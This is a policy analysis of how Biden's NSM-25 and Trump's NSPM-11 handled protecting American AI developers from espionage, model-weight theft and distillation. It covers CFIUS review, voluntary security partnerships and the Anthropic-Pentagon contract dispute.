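NSM-25 gave AI companies no orders, so a developer could not violate it, though it could lose the government's help. Section 3.2 uses the word "shall" four times, each time to instruct part of the executive branch: the National Security Council staff and ODNI are to review intelligence priorities, ODNI is to identify critical nodes, the agencies working with it are to reduce the risks to those nodes, and CFIUS is to consider foreign access to AI secrets. Biden also wrote that the government "must guard against" gray-zone methods. The section does not require companies to secure their model weights, screen their staff or report thefts.

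The memorandum came closest to staff screening in section 3.1, where Biden asked for "appropriate vetting" of the foreign experts whom three departments were helping to enter the country. In the CNAS comments, Constanza Vidal Bustamante asked whether the same vetting would apply to private-sector workers. The memorandum did not specify this, and it gave employers no role in the vetting.

Model testing was voluntary too. Section 3.3 uses the word "voluntary" for testing five times, and the order to test at least two frontier models was "subject to private sector cooperation". The AI Safety Institute had announced agreements with two American companies that August, the law firm Covington told its clients in November 2024. Biden was asking for little more than the institute had already arranged. The Energy Department had to finish its first tests of a model for nuclear risks within 30 days of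 receiving it, so the deadline never took effect if the developer didn't hand the model over.

The closing provisions stop a company from suing the government over the memorandum. They also leave every agency's existing legal powers intact, so a prosecutor could still subpoena a developer's records, as with any other business.

The memorandum came closest to imposing real obligations on companies that sold AI for national security systems, the computer systems used for intelligence, military command and similar work. The NSA's director had until 23 March 2025 to issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in those systems. The guidance would bind agencies, which could pass it on to suppliers through contracts. But it would protect the government's copy of a model and not the developer's own, which a thief could still target.

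### Why Biden could not simply order it

Every kind of presidential directive needs a legal power behind it, so a different title would not have given the memorandum more force over AI companies. The president's own powers extend much further over federal agencies than over private companies. In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that the war effort depended on steel. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president who, on national security grounds, ordered AI developers to rebuild their security would have faced much the same objection.

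A binding duty on AI companies needed a statute, a power that Congress had already delegated, or a contract. In October 2024 no federal statute required developers to protect model weights. In Executive Order 14110, Biden had used a delegated power, the Defense Production Act, to make developers report on their security. Requiring specific security measures would have relied on a broader reading of the act, and a company might well have challenged it in court. Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. Section 3.2 does not invoke any statute, and its only effect on private business comes through a committee that already had statutory powers.

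### The clause that reaches private deals

Section 3.2(d) instructs CFIUS, whose powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act. The committee has nine members, led by the Treasury Secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). The Director of National Intelligence also sits on it, without a vote.

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign buyer control of an American company, whatever the company makes. In 2018 Congress let it also review minority investments that come with influence or access, if the company deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. This could cover a foreign fund that buys 6 per cent of an AI developer and gets a board observer's seat and quarterly briefings from the engineers. A purely passive stake of the same size would normally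 escape review.

The fund and the developer can usually choose whether to notify CFIUS. They must file if a foreign government is acquiring a substantial interest in this kind of company, or if the company makes certain export-controlled technology. Many file even when they don't have to, because CFIUS rarely reopens a deal it has cleared but can investigate an unreported one years later. The president can then order the investor to sell.

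CFIUS answers a short filing, called a declaration, within 30 days. A full notice starts a 45-day review, which the Treasury runs with a second agency, using ODNI's analysis of the threat from the investor. Officials consider that threat together with the company's weak points and the likely damage to national security. If they still have concerns, they can investigate for another 45 days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide. The process takes at most 120 days, but companies often withdraw a notice and refile it, which restarts the process. CFIUS reported that companies withdrew 61 of the notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of those.

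When CFIUS assesses the damage a deal could do, Biden's memorandum requires it to consider, "as appropriate", whether the deal would give foreigners access to proprietary information on training techniques, algorithmic improvements, hardware advances, critical technical artifacts or other insights into making and using powerful AI. In the example, the quarterly briefing would now deserve more attention than the 6 per cent stake. Officials might ask whether the engineers' slides show training settings, or whether the observer would read about failed experiments. They could still approve the deal, because the clause only requires them to consider the question.

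The clause added little to the committee's legal powers. In September 2022 Biden had signed Executive Order 14083, the first order to give the committee formal presidential direction on risks since its creation in 1975. According to the White House's *President Biden Signs Executive Order to Ensure Robust Reviews* (2022), that order named AI as a field in which CFIUS should consider American technological leadership. It left the committee's procedures and jurisdiction unchanged, and CFIUS could already consider any national security risk from a deal within its jurisdiction. The statute also gave Biden the authority to add factors. NSM-25 gave the committee a more detailed checklist, which was still useful because a reviewer who thinks of AI theft as copying weights might not worry about a regular talk on training methods.

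### What CFIUS can and cannot make a developer do

CFIUS can set binding conditions before it clears a deal. In 2025 its conditions included limits on sharing trade secrets, access for authorised people only, separate computer networks, government-approved security officers, and outside audits. The committee adopted such measures for 25 of that year's notices, about 12 per cent, and was monitoring 234 sets of conditions at the end of the year. It can penalise companies that break its conditions, and imposed four penalties in 2024.

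These terms could amount to a real security standard for a developer with a foreign investor, leaving its model better protected than before the investment. However, the law allows CFIUS to address only risks that arise from the deal. The committee could keep the fund's observer away from the weights, but it could not make the developer defend them against hackers unconnected to the fund. A developer with only American investors would have no conditions to meet, even if its security were worse.

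The clause also fits poorly with the problem it was supposed to address. Biden placed it directly after his warning about gray-zone methods such as forced technology transfer and data localisation, and it is the only specific task that follows. Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024), in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*, read it as an order to examine deals that give access through those methods. But CFIUS reviews foreign investment in American businesses. It has no power over a foreign law that makes an American company keep its servers, and perhaps a copy of its model, in another country, or over research partnerships without an investment, or over a Chinese start-up like Linwei Ding's.

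Outsiders cannot tell whether the clause changed any decision, because the law requires CFIUS to keep its cases confidential. The discussion of risks in the committee's annual report for 2025 cites Executive Order 14083 and Trump's America First Investment Policy but not NSM-25, although the memorandum was in force all year. None of the 11 deals that presidents have blocked since 1990 involved a frontier AI developer. This is only weak evidence that the clause had no effect, since worried parties usually drop a deal before it reaches the president, as they did with seven of the notices from 2025.

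CFIUS also had less capacity to ask new questions. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reported that lapses in government funding paused review deadlines for more than 120 days in 2025. Compliance visits fell from 79 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The firm attributed this more to staff losses and competing duties than to reduced interest in enforcement.

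Section 3.2(d) lapsed when Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, but its main idea survived in Executive Order 14083 and in a science and technology strategy published that August, in which the White House told CFIUS to consider American technology leadership when assessing risks. Covington noted that the administration planned to expand the committee's jurisdiction over critical technologies, which could matter more than Biden's clause did. CFIUS lists AI among the technologies it concentrates on, but the legal definition of a critical technology depends largely on export controls. A start-up whose software is not export-controlled may be able to sell a minority stake without any review.

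### A suspected theft in November 2024

Suppose that on 18 November 2024, 25 days after Biden signed NSM-25, a security engineer at an AI developer notices that a colleague's account copied 800 gigabytes to private storage overnight. The files probably include the weights of the company's best model, and the colleague has booked a flight abroad for Friday.

| Question | Under NSM-25 | What else might apply |
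|---|---|---|
| Must the developer report it? | No | Executive Order 14110, securities rules or a government contract |
| Must it secure its other copies? | No | A contract or CFIUS conditions, if it has any |
| May it ask for help? | Yes, and policy favours "appropriate" assistance | It could always call the FBI |
| Must the FBI investigate? | No specific order | The FBI's ordinary powers over theft and espionage |
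| Must ODNI act? | Only on its general reviews, due in January and April 2025 | Nothing specific to this company |
| Must CFIUS act? | No, unless a foreign investor is involved | Its powers under section 721 |

Other rules that might have required a developer to report stolen model weights had gaps. Developers covered by the reporting rule in Executive Order 14110 had to tell the Commerce Department who held their weights. Their next report after a theft should arguably have mentioned it, but the rule was not designed to give prompt notice of thefts. Publicly traded companies, such as Google's parent, must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. That rule did not cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which were privately owned.

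Federal trade-secret law gives the developer a reason to have good security but does not require it. A stolen file counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. If hundreds of employees could copy the weights and nobody checked the logs, an employee accused of stealing them could argue that the company had not treated them as a secret. But this requirement affects the company only after a theft, and judges decide case by case what was reasonable.

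The important decision is whether to call the FBI in the first few days. If the developer calls on Tuesday, agents may be able to get a warrant for the private storage account before the flight. But the developer's lawyers might prefer to spend two weeks finding out what the files contained, because the suspicion could be wrong and a public case would alarm customers. NSM-25 left that choice entirely to the developer and set no deadline for any agency to respond to a call.

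### What the 2024 commentary covered

Few early commentators discussed what companies should have to do about theft. CSIS paid the subject more attention than most. It expected the memorandum to involve national security agencies in protecting AI companies, and it thought it "far from clear" that the industry as a whole was prepared for serious attacks. CSIS also thought the memorandum would show AI companies what the government wanted from them, but its discussion of theft described what the government would do and identified no obligations for the companies.

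Janet Egan of CNAS wrote that data centres were unlikely to hold off sophisticated state hackers "without greater engagement from the national security community". Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the think tank's technology programme, said that a few private companies were pushing the frontier and "governing themselves". He wanted Washington and the leading developers to adopt a new model of shared governance and information-sharing. Such a model could have included binding rules, but he did not propose any.

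Only the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, clearly asked for compulsory rules. In its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), policy specialist Hamza Chaudhry called for a move "from voluntary commitments toward compulsory requirements for safe AI". The statement listed protection from foreign interference among the memorandum's subjects, but Chaudhry's demand was about safety in general. It could have covered a rule on guarding model weights, though he did not ask for one. He also warned against a purely competitive approach and wanted the United States to work with its strategic competitors.

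Most legal and civil liberties commentary was about the government's own use of AI. Just Security published reactions from nine experts the day after the memorandum's release, covering surveillance, immigration decisions, waivers from safeguards and the lack of outside oversight. Bill Drexel was the only one to discuss the theft of AI models, and he welcomed the counterintelligence measures. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, came closest to discussing the memorandum's legal force. He wrote that the government seemed to recognise that it was "a facilitator, a coordinator, and a customer" and not in control.

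Lawyers advising companies had little to report on theft. Covington's November alert discussed testing, government purchasing and risk rules for agencies at length, but covered section 3.2 in two sentences near the end. Parrish and colleagues covered it in a few paragraphs of their summary. The reactions they collected came from the American Civil Liberties Union, which objected that national security agencies would police themselves, and from the technology trade association ITI, which praised the AI Safety Institute's role.

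The lack of any minimum security standard against theft attracted almost no public argument in the month after the memorandum was issued. This was understandable, because Section 3.2 is a very small part of the memorandum, while the rules for agencies affected surveillance and military force. Civil liberties groups also had good reason to concentrate on the powers the government was giving itself.

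### Help first, or a minimum standard

Offering help was arguably the right first step. Biden could immediately order agencies to help, while a statute might have taken years. The agencies also didn't yet know enough to write good rules, because ODNI's list of weak points was not due until April 2025. A standard written in October 2024 might have required guarded server rooms and ignored distillation, which Biden left out of section 3.2. Companies under attack also have their own reasons to spend more on security. Sam Howell of CNAS wrote that, anecdotally, several large chip companies had reported unprecedented attempts to steal their designs and had greatly increased their security spending.

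Pugh, in *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, argued that Washington should be careful not to restrict its own companies too much, because China would not respect American limits. This argument is stronger against limits on what developers may build than against security rules, which are meant to keep their work away from those same competitors. But security rules can also slow companies down, since researchers who must wait for permission to use a model's weights get less done. The preference for voluntary measures outlasted the Biden administration. Trump's order of June 2026 set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities "in voluntary coordination with the AI industry", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

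The main objection to relying on government help is that a spy can choose the easiest target. Suppose five developers have models of similar quality. Four of them each have a 2 per cent chance of losing their weights in a given year, and the fifth, which is careless, has a 20 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − (0.98⁴ × 0.80), or about 26 per cent. If government help halves the risk at the four careful companies, that chance falls to about 23 per cent. If the careless company's risk falls to 2 per cent instead, it falls to about 10 per cent.

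Voluntary help will probably go to companies that already take security seriously, because they are the ones likely to ask for it. A minimum standard would also apply to the careless company, whether or not it wanted help. The figures are invented, and a real standard might be too weak to stop a determined intelligence service. But the calculation shows why average security matters less than the weakest security among developers with comparable models. Competition cannot be relied on to make every company protect itself, since the four careful developers have no way to make the fifth improve.

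On balance, starting with help was defensible in October 2024. The bigger fault in section 3.2 is that it had no planned second step. In section 3.1, Biden told several agencies to assess whether they needed new legal authority to encourage investment in AI. He did not ask anyone to assess whether the government needed new authority to protect AI from theft, or to find out how secure the developers were. The yearly reports to the president under section 6 had to include a "plan for further action". ODNI or the Commerce Department could have proposed a minimum standard there, but the first report was due six months after Biden left office.

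## What the Trump administration dropped, kept and replaced

Trump left NSM-25 in force for 501 days after he returned to office, so ODNI, CFIUS and the other bodies named in section 3.2 still had to follow it, even though he had promised to undo Biden's main order on AI. When he replaced the memorandum, he kept the idea of helping AI developers against spies and made the help more specific, but he dropped most of the other tasks in section 3.2.

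### In force, but under review

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 along with several dozen other Biden directives. Section 4.8 of the order had called for the memorandum, but the memorandum stayed in force because it rested on Biden's own authority over the agencies. The AI Safety Institute survived for a similar reason. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* explained that the Commerce Department had created the institute under its existing powers, though the institute could now expect intense scrutiny.

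The revocation of Executive Order 14110 left the memorandum referring to an order that was no longer in force. The memorandum took definitions such as "dual-use foundation model" from that order and described several tasks as additions to ones in it. Section 3.2 was hardly affected, because it relied on two separate directives, NSM-12 for intelligence priorities and Executive Order 14083 for foreign investment.

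Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It set a policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance" and told three White House advisers to review everything officials had done under the revoked order. Agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind any of their actions that conflicted with this policy. According to its opening, NSM-25 fulfils section 4.8 of the revoked order, so it presumably came under the review. But agency heads can withdraw only their own agencies' rules, so Trump would have to withdraw the memorandum himself.

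Section 3.2 seems unlikely to have failed such a review, since keeping foreign spies out of American companies is not an obstacle to American dominance. Steptoe's *The Trump Administration's AI Agenda* quotes Vice President JD Vance making a similar promise at a summit in Paris in February 2025: "We will safeguard American AI and chip technologies from theft and misuse."

Early observers could not tell whether Trump would keep NSM-25. Shaw, in a January 2025 post for the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that Trump could rescind it on his first day, but that national security policy had traditionally changed less between presidents than other policy. In April, the host of the Just Security podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* described the memorandum as still in place. Her guest Joshua Geltzer, a former legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, thought it was presumably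 under review and said that the national security side of AI policy was "in the wait and see mode".

Civilian agencies had clearer instructions after 3 April, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced Biden's guidance on how they should use and buy AI. The new guidance did not apply to the Defense Department or the Intelligence Community. In January, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) had pointed out that Biden's executive order and the first OMB memo only partly covered the national security agencies, and that NSM-25 filled the gap. If Trump had rescinded NSM-25 without replacing it, the military and the intelligence agencies would have lost their main policy on AI. That may be why he waited, though he has not said so. He also dealt with Biden's other AI directives one at a time. According to CounselStack, an order on AI infrastructure that Biden signed six days before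 leaving office stayed in force until 23 July 2025.

### Deadlines that fell to another president

The day after Biden signed NSM-25, Vivek Chilukuri wrote in comments for CNAS that meeting any deadline past 20 January 2025 "will depend on the next administration choosing to take up the baton". He was discussing an economic assessment in section 3.1, but the warning also applied to every dated task in section 3.2. He hoped the next president would make the memorandum a priority, because agencies often resist reform and would need pressure from the top for many years.

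| Date | Task for countering espionage | Also due that day |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2025 | NSC staff and ODNI recommend changes to intelligence priorities | A White House meeting on faster visas for people who work with sensitive technologies |
| 22 April 2025 | ODNI identifies critical nodes and lists the likely ways to attack them | An economic assessment of American AI companies, and voluntary tests of at least two frontier AI models |
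| 21 July 2025 | ODNI reports to the president on the Intelligence Community's work | The AI Safety Institute's first report on its tests |

ODNI has published nothing from the middle column, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone finished the work.

An ODNI analyst with a half-finished list of critical nodes in March 2025 would still have been under a binding order to complete it. The list would be useful to any president, and Vance had just promised to prevent the kind of theft it concerned. But a White House review might cancel the project the next week, and completing one of Biden's assignments was unlikely to earn anyone a promotion. The analyst's superiors could reasonably have decided to finish the list, file it and do little more.

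The part of the task most at risk was therefore Biden's instruction to keep reducing the risks to critical nodes "on an ongoing basis", which had no deadline. This would have meant years of visits, warnings and negotiations with companies. An agency could finish a classified list without a senior official regularly asking about it, but it probably couldn't keep up this longer work.

### The AI Action Plan

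Executive Order 14179 called for an action plan within 180 days, by 22 July 2025. The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) one day after that deadline. The plan contains more than 90 federal policy goals, according to R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, and groups them under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Its introduction warns against American technology being "misused or stolen", a line that CNAS included in its annotated excerpts.

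The AI Action Plan addresses espionage against developers in one short passage, "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations". It recommends that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the intelligence agencies work with leading American AI developers to help them protect their work from hackers, insiders and other threats. *What the U.S. AI Action Plan Means For Cyber Defenders*, a summary by the security company Wiz, describes this as an instruction to agencies to collaborate with developers.

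The AI Action Plan's passage is narrower than section 3.2 of Biden's memorandum and a little more practical. Biden's policy covered universities and civil society groups, while the plan concentrates on leading developers. The plan mentions insiders as a present danger to AI companies, whereas Biden's policy listed them among the methods that rival states had used in the past. But the plan sets no date and proposes no standard for developers to meet. Companies would protect themselves with help from the agencies. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA, Georgetown University's archive of AI policy documents, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector.

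The plan also directed Homeland Security to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Banks, hospitals and other industries already use such centres to warn each other about attacks. According to Wiz, which quotes the plan, the new centre is meant to share AI security threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". AI development is not one of the 16 official sectors, which is why IAPS had proposed adding it. The centre might therefore not serve a developer whose weights a foreign service was trying to steal, although it would clearly serve a hospital using an AI system.

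For the next ten months, the government had two policies on protecting AI developers. NSM-25 was binding, though its deadlines had all passed, while the president's staff cared about the Action Plan. The two were similar enough that an agency helping a developer could have cited either.

### Why Trump replaced the memorandum

By April 2026 officials had been working on a replacement for NSM-25 for months, according to ThePrint. Trump signed the replacement, NSPM-11, on 5 June. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, calls NSM-25 outdated and says it had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single vendors.

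The memorandum's text gives little support to the complaint about vendors. In section 4.1, Biden told a working group to recommend purchasing rules that would give the government "access to a wide range of AI systems" and keep the market competitive. In practice, the government may still have come to rely heavily on one company, because Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial large language model approved for classified networks. Neither complaint concerns espionage. Trump's stated reasons for cancelling NSM-25 did not address section 3.2, which was cancelled because it was part of the same document.

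NSPM-11 is six pages long, compared with nearly 40 for Biden's NSM-25. Trump addressed it to 15 officials, down from 26, and the Commerce Secretary is not among them. Under NSM-25, Commerce had helped look for critical nodes and had run the voluntary safety tests through the AI Safety Institute. Trump made the Defense Department, the Energy Department, ODNI and the NSA responsible for protecting developers.

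| Section 3.2 of NSM-25 | Closest provision in NSPM-11 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate Government assistance" to companies, universities and civil society | Section 4(c): partnerships with "willing" companies | Names the agencies, the kinds of help and a deadline, but covers only companies |
| Review of intelligence priorities on spying against American AI | Section 4(e): collection on foreign AI | Orders action instead of a review, but on a different subject |
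| List of critical nodes and ways to attack them | None | Section 4(c) mentions data centres |
| Guarding against forced technology transfer and data localisation | None | |
| CFIUS to consider access to AI secrets | None | Executive Order 14083 still applies |
| No mention of distillation | Section 4(c): help against "malicious distillation attacks" | New |

### Partnerships with willing companies

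In section 4(c) of the White House memorandum, Trump gave the Defense Secretary, the Energy Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with willing companies to "help secure America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", including from distillation. The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center.

The section lists six kinds of help that a partnership "may include":

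- sharing intelligence on threats
- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack a company's systems to find weak points before a real attacker does
- help with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies cannot carry out alone
- better physical and digital security at data centres
- technical support like that given to the companies that supply the military

For the last of these, the NSA could offer a developer the free services it already provides to military suppliers, such as blocking connections to websites that hackers control. Joint research could test defences against the tools a foreign intelligence service actually uses, which the agencies may have collected but a company would never see.

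This is a clear improvement on section 3.2(a), in which Biden promised assistance without naming an agency, a service or a date. It also reflects how the threat had changed. Policy documents hardly mentioned distillation in October 2024, but by June 2026 the White House had been publicly complaining about it for six weeks.

The word "willing" is the weak point, because the agencies had to offer partnerships but developers did not have to accept them, and a developer that did accept promised nothing about its own security. Trump left the agencies free to decide what to ask for in return. They could have made monitoring of staff accounts a condition of receiving classified warnings, which would have come close to the compact that Feith proposed to Congress later that summer. They could also have asked only for a telephone number and a yearly meeting, which would still have counted as a partnership.

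Section 4(c) does not name the FBI, although the bureau would investigate if a foreign intelligence service recruited an engineer in California. The FBI's director did receive the memorandum, and the bureau belongs to the "national security enterprise", NSPM-11's term for the agencies with a security role. Section 2(a) directs all these agencies to maintain "deep, proactive partnerships with industry", but its stated aim is to get the best models to government users without delay. DiMolfetta described the purpose the same way. An FBI office could follow that section by building a close relationship with a developer and discussing only the purchase of its products.

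If the suspected theft of 800 gigabytes described in the previous section happened on 18 October 2026, two weeks after the deadline, a developer without a partnership would be no better off than it would have been in 2024. Commerce no longer requires it to report who holds its weights. A developer with a good partnership might have discovered in a joint exercise that a single account could copy so much. It would probably also know whom to call at the NSA, and that contact could bring in the FBI the same day, but the developer would still be free not to call anyone.

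### Collection on foreign AI

Section 4(e) requires the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies", along with foreign uses of AI and foreign AI policies, where they threaten American national security, economic security or competitiveness. The Secretary of State must work out how to share the findings with allies.

This is stronger in form than section 3.2(b)(i), because Trump ordered the collection itself, while Biden had ordered a review that would lead to recommendations. But NSPM-11 directs intelligence officers to learn what foreign developers are building and how foreign governments use it, whereas under NSM-25 they were to learn which foreign services were trying to steal from American developers. A report on the number of chips in a new Chinese data centre would fully meet Trump's order without revealing anything about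 a spy at an American company.

The subjects do overlap. If a Chinese model suddenly improves at a skill in which one American model is unusually strong, analysts might ask whether the Chinese developer distilled the American model or stole something. Intercepted discussions about training a model could mention where the data came from. But someone looking mainly for threats to American AI companies would choose different targets, such as the intelligence officers who recruit engineers abroad.

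Rescinding NSM-25 probably did not lower the rank of AI espionage among the government's intelligence priorities. If the Director raised that rank after the 2025 review, the change stays in the framework until someone reverses it. The rescission did end the written presidential instruction that gave officials a reason to defend the rank when other subjects competed for the same analysts.

### Baseline security for government systems

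Section 5(e) comes closest to a security standard. It gives the Director of National Intelligence, the Defense Secretary and the director of the NSA 120 days to write a joint strategy and guidance establishing "baseline AI security practices". The stated aim is to protect "America's most critical AI systems", which could easily include a leading developer's models. But the practices are "for the national security enterprise", so they bind agencies.

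Trump's version is broader than the minimum cybersecurity guidance that Biden had ordered from the NSA, because it covers risk management as well as security. It also has more force. A week after NSPM-11, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) required agencies to comply with all directives from the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for national security systems. The committee can now order an agency to act against a known or reasonably suspected threat, a power that nobody in the government has over a private developer's servers.

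The practices could reach developers through contracts. Crowell & Moring expected agencies to turn the policies in section 2 of the memorandum into contract requirements. One of those policies is that no company or adversary should be able to disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which American forces depend. A Chinese hacker who broke into a developer's network could do that by tampering with a model before delivery, so a contracting officer would have good reason to ask how the developer protects its computers.

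That argument works for sabotage but much less well for theft, because copying a model's weights does not disable, degrade or modify anything, and the military's copy works as well as before. But Section 2 also requires measures to protect the "appropriate confidentiality" of AI systems across the national security enterprise. An agency could read this as covering the weights wherever the supplier keeps them, because the model it buys is often nearly the same as the one sold to the public. It could equally read the requirement as covering only the copy on its own network, which would be cheaper for everyone involved. The wording of the first contracts will show which reading the agencies chose.

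### What has no counterpart

NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the critical-node list. Its opening section promises "a secure and resilient supply chain that cannot be severed in times of conflict", but this mostly concerns the risk that a vendor might withdraw its product. Section 4(c) covers data centres, which are probably the most important nodes for protecting weights, but it doesn't cover chip factories, data suppliers or the open-source software that every developer uses. If ODNI completed Biden's list in 2025, the agencies can still consult it, but they are no longer under orders to keep it current or reduce the risks it identifies.

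The instruction to CFIUS also disappeared, though this is a smaller loss. Trump had already set out his own approach to foreign investment in his February 2025 America First Investment Policy memorandum, noted in Open Legal Blog Archive's *February 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025). That policy deals mainly with who is investing, and is strictest towards investors linked to China. Biden's instruction had directed CFIUS to consider what an investor of any nationality would learn. A Gulf fund with a seat on a start-up's board and regular briefings on training methods might therefore get an easier review than it would have under NSM-25.

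Trump dropped the term "critical technical artifacts" and its definition. NSPM-11 instead defines the "AI technology stack", a list of the layers that make up AI, from chips and cloud services through data and models to applications. Biden's term covered the things whose theft would save a rival the most money, which gave officials at least a rough way to decide what to protect first. The new list doesn't help an agency choose between guarding one developer's training code and another's customer software, because it includes both.

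Section 3.2 also covered AI work by universities and civil society groups, but section 4(c) offers partnerships only to companies. Most university groups hold nothing as valuable as a frontier AI model's weights, but they develop training methods that developers later adopt, and they have far less money for security than those developers.

The sharpest reversal is on foreign talent. Biden had made it a national security priority to help highly skilled noncitizens enter the country and work on AI. NSPM-11 has provisions for hiring technical staff into government and for a reserve of outside experts, but none on immigration. Constanza Vidal Bustamante of CNAS called Biden's policy "a bold statement" in the middle of an election campaign, and expected opposition from both parties because the memorandum had little to offer American workers. Paul Scharre thought the policy was right, and called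 existing barriers to skilled immigration the country's "biggest own-goal" in the competition over AI.

Under Biden's NSM-25, officials would vet foreign experts as part of bringing them to the United States quickly. NSPM-11 keeps only the vetting, as a service that agencies can provide to a developer. A Chinese-born engineer at an American company might reasonably conclude that the government still has a policy for investigating people like him but no longer has one for recruiting them. If enough such engineers left for China, their employers would lose knowledge without any espionage.

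The reserve of experts could create a small security risk. People who move between several developers and agencies take what they know with them, which would make them attractive recruits for a foreign intelligence service. Crowell & Moring noted that the memorandum does not explain how the reserve will work, on what terms the government might gain access to companies' staff and proprietary knowledge, or whether companies will feel obliged to take part.

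### Contracts and the dispute with Anthropic

Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. It follows a dispute with Anthropic, which would not let the military use Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. On 27 February 2026 Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two lawsuits.

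The government broke with Anthropic in the same month that the company published some of the most detailed public evidence yet of Chinese distillation. The timing was awkward for anyone trying to protect American models, because Anthropic had become one of the government's best sources on the problem and one of the most obvious targets.

NSPM-11 only partly resolves this conflict. The order in section 3(b) applies to contracts, while the partnerships in section 4(c) require only that a company be willing. A developer that had lost its contracts could therefore, in principle, still get help against spies. The exception for sharing threat intelligence would also help, but the head of the agency must personally report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. Officials could therefore use it to keep warning such a company about foreign hackers only if the agency head were willing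 to report it.

There are signs that the government was ready to be flexible. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reports that the NSA was still using Anthropic's Mythos model. The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026) reports that some officials saw the new memorandum as political cover for the Pentagon to quietly back down.

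Developers have probably still noticed the dispute. A useful security partnership requires a company to show officials its weak points, including the results of failed exercises and the names of staff with access to weights. A company in court against the government, or one that thinks it might be next, has reason to hold some of this back. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official now at CFR, described the threat intelligence and the help against distillation as incentives that the government pairs with lucrative contracts, with termination as the fallback. That approach is sensible for bargaining over how the military uses AI but poorly suited to distributing protection against spies.

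### How others judged NSPM-11

As in 2024, most of the commentary was about the government's own use of AI. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that he did not see NSPM-11 "as a dramatic break", and approved of its emphasis on testing and keeping systems controllable. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, also found more continuity than change beneath the rhetoric. Horowitz had some reason to favor that conclusion, but Shanahan's agreement makes it more convincing.

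Both presidents treated theft by foreign states as a national security problem and offered developers help without requiring them to secure anything. Trump's offer was more detailed, but he dropped Biden's requests that agencies learn more about the spies, the weak points and the investors.

Nguyen and Horowitz assessed NSPM-11 for CFR. Nguyen pointed out that it does not settle whether the developer, the president, the courts or Congress decides the limits on military use of a model. He wanted Congress to write the memorandum's main provisions into law and pay for independent testing. Horowitz was more worried about trust. He thought the language on accountability was good but doubted that people would believe this White House would follow it. Trust matters at least as much for section 4(c), which depends entirely on developers volunteering.

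In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected to the loss of NSM-25's accompanying framework, which had banned some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses and set minimum safeguards for them. NSPM-11 rescinded that framework and put nothing comparable in its text, although Trump ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days.

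EPIC also criticised the memorandum for promising to respect the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. The group was writing about government AI systems, but its point also applies to section 4(c), because many of the people whom agencies might vet for a developer are permanent residents or visa holders. The memorandum sets no rules for that vetting, such as what an agency may tell an employer or how an engineer could challenge a mistake.

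In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Michael Klare (2026) took NSPM-11 and a 2 June executive order on AI security as evidence that the Trump administration had moved to a "more cautious, custodial stance" after leaving companies fairly free to act as they chose. The distillation clause and the offer to secure data centres support that reading, but the memorandum gives much more space to repeated instructions to adopt AI faster, which count against it.

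### What had appeared by the deadlines

The deadline of 3 October 2026 applied to the partnerships in section 4(c), the security practices in section 5(e), new testing methods and several other projects. No known public report shows that agencies completed any of them. Agencies only had to finish a draft of the security practices by that date, because four White House officials were to review it before publication. Partnerships could exist unannounced, since a developer might not want spies to know which of its defences the NSA had been testing.

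In September, within the 120 days, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory on Chinese distillation that served the same purpose as section 4(c). But the advisory was public and addressed to everyone, and the agencies could have published it without NSPM-11.

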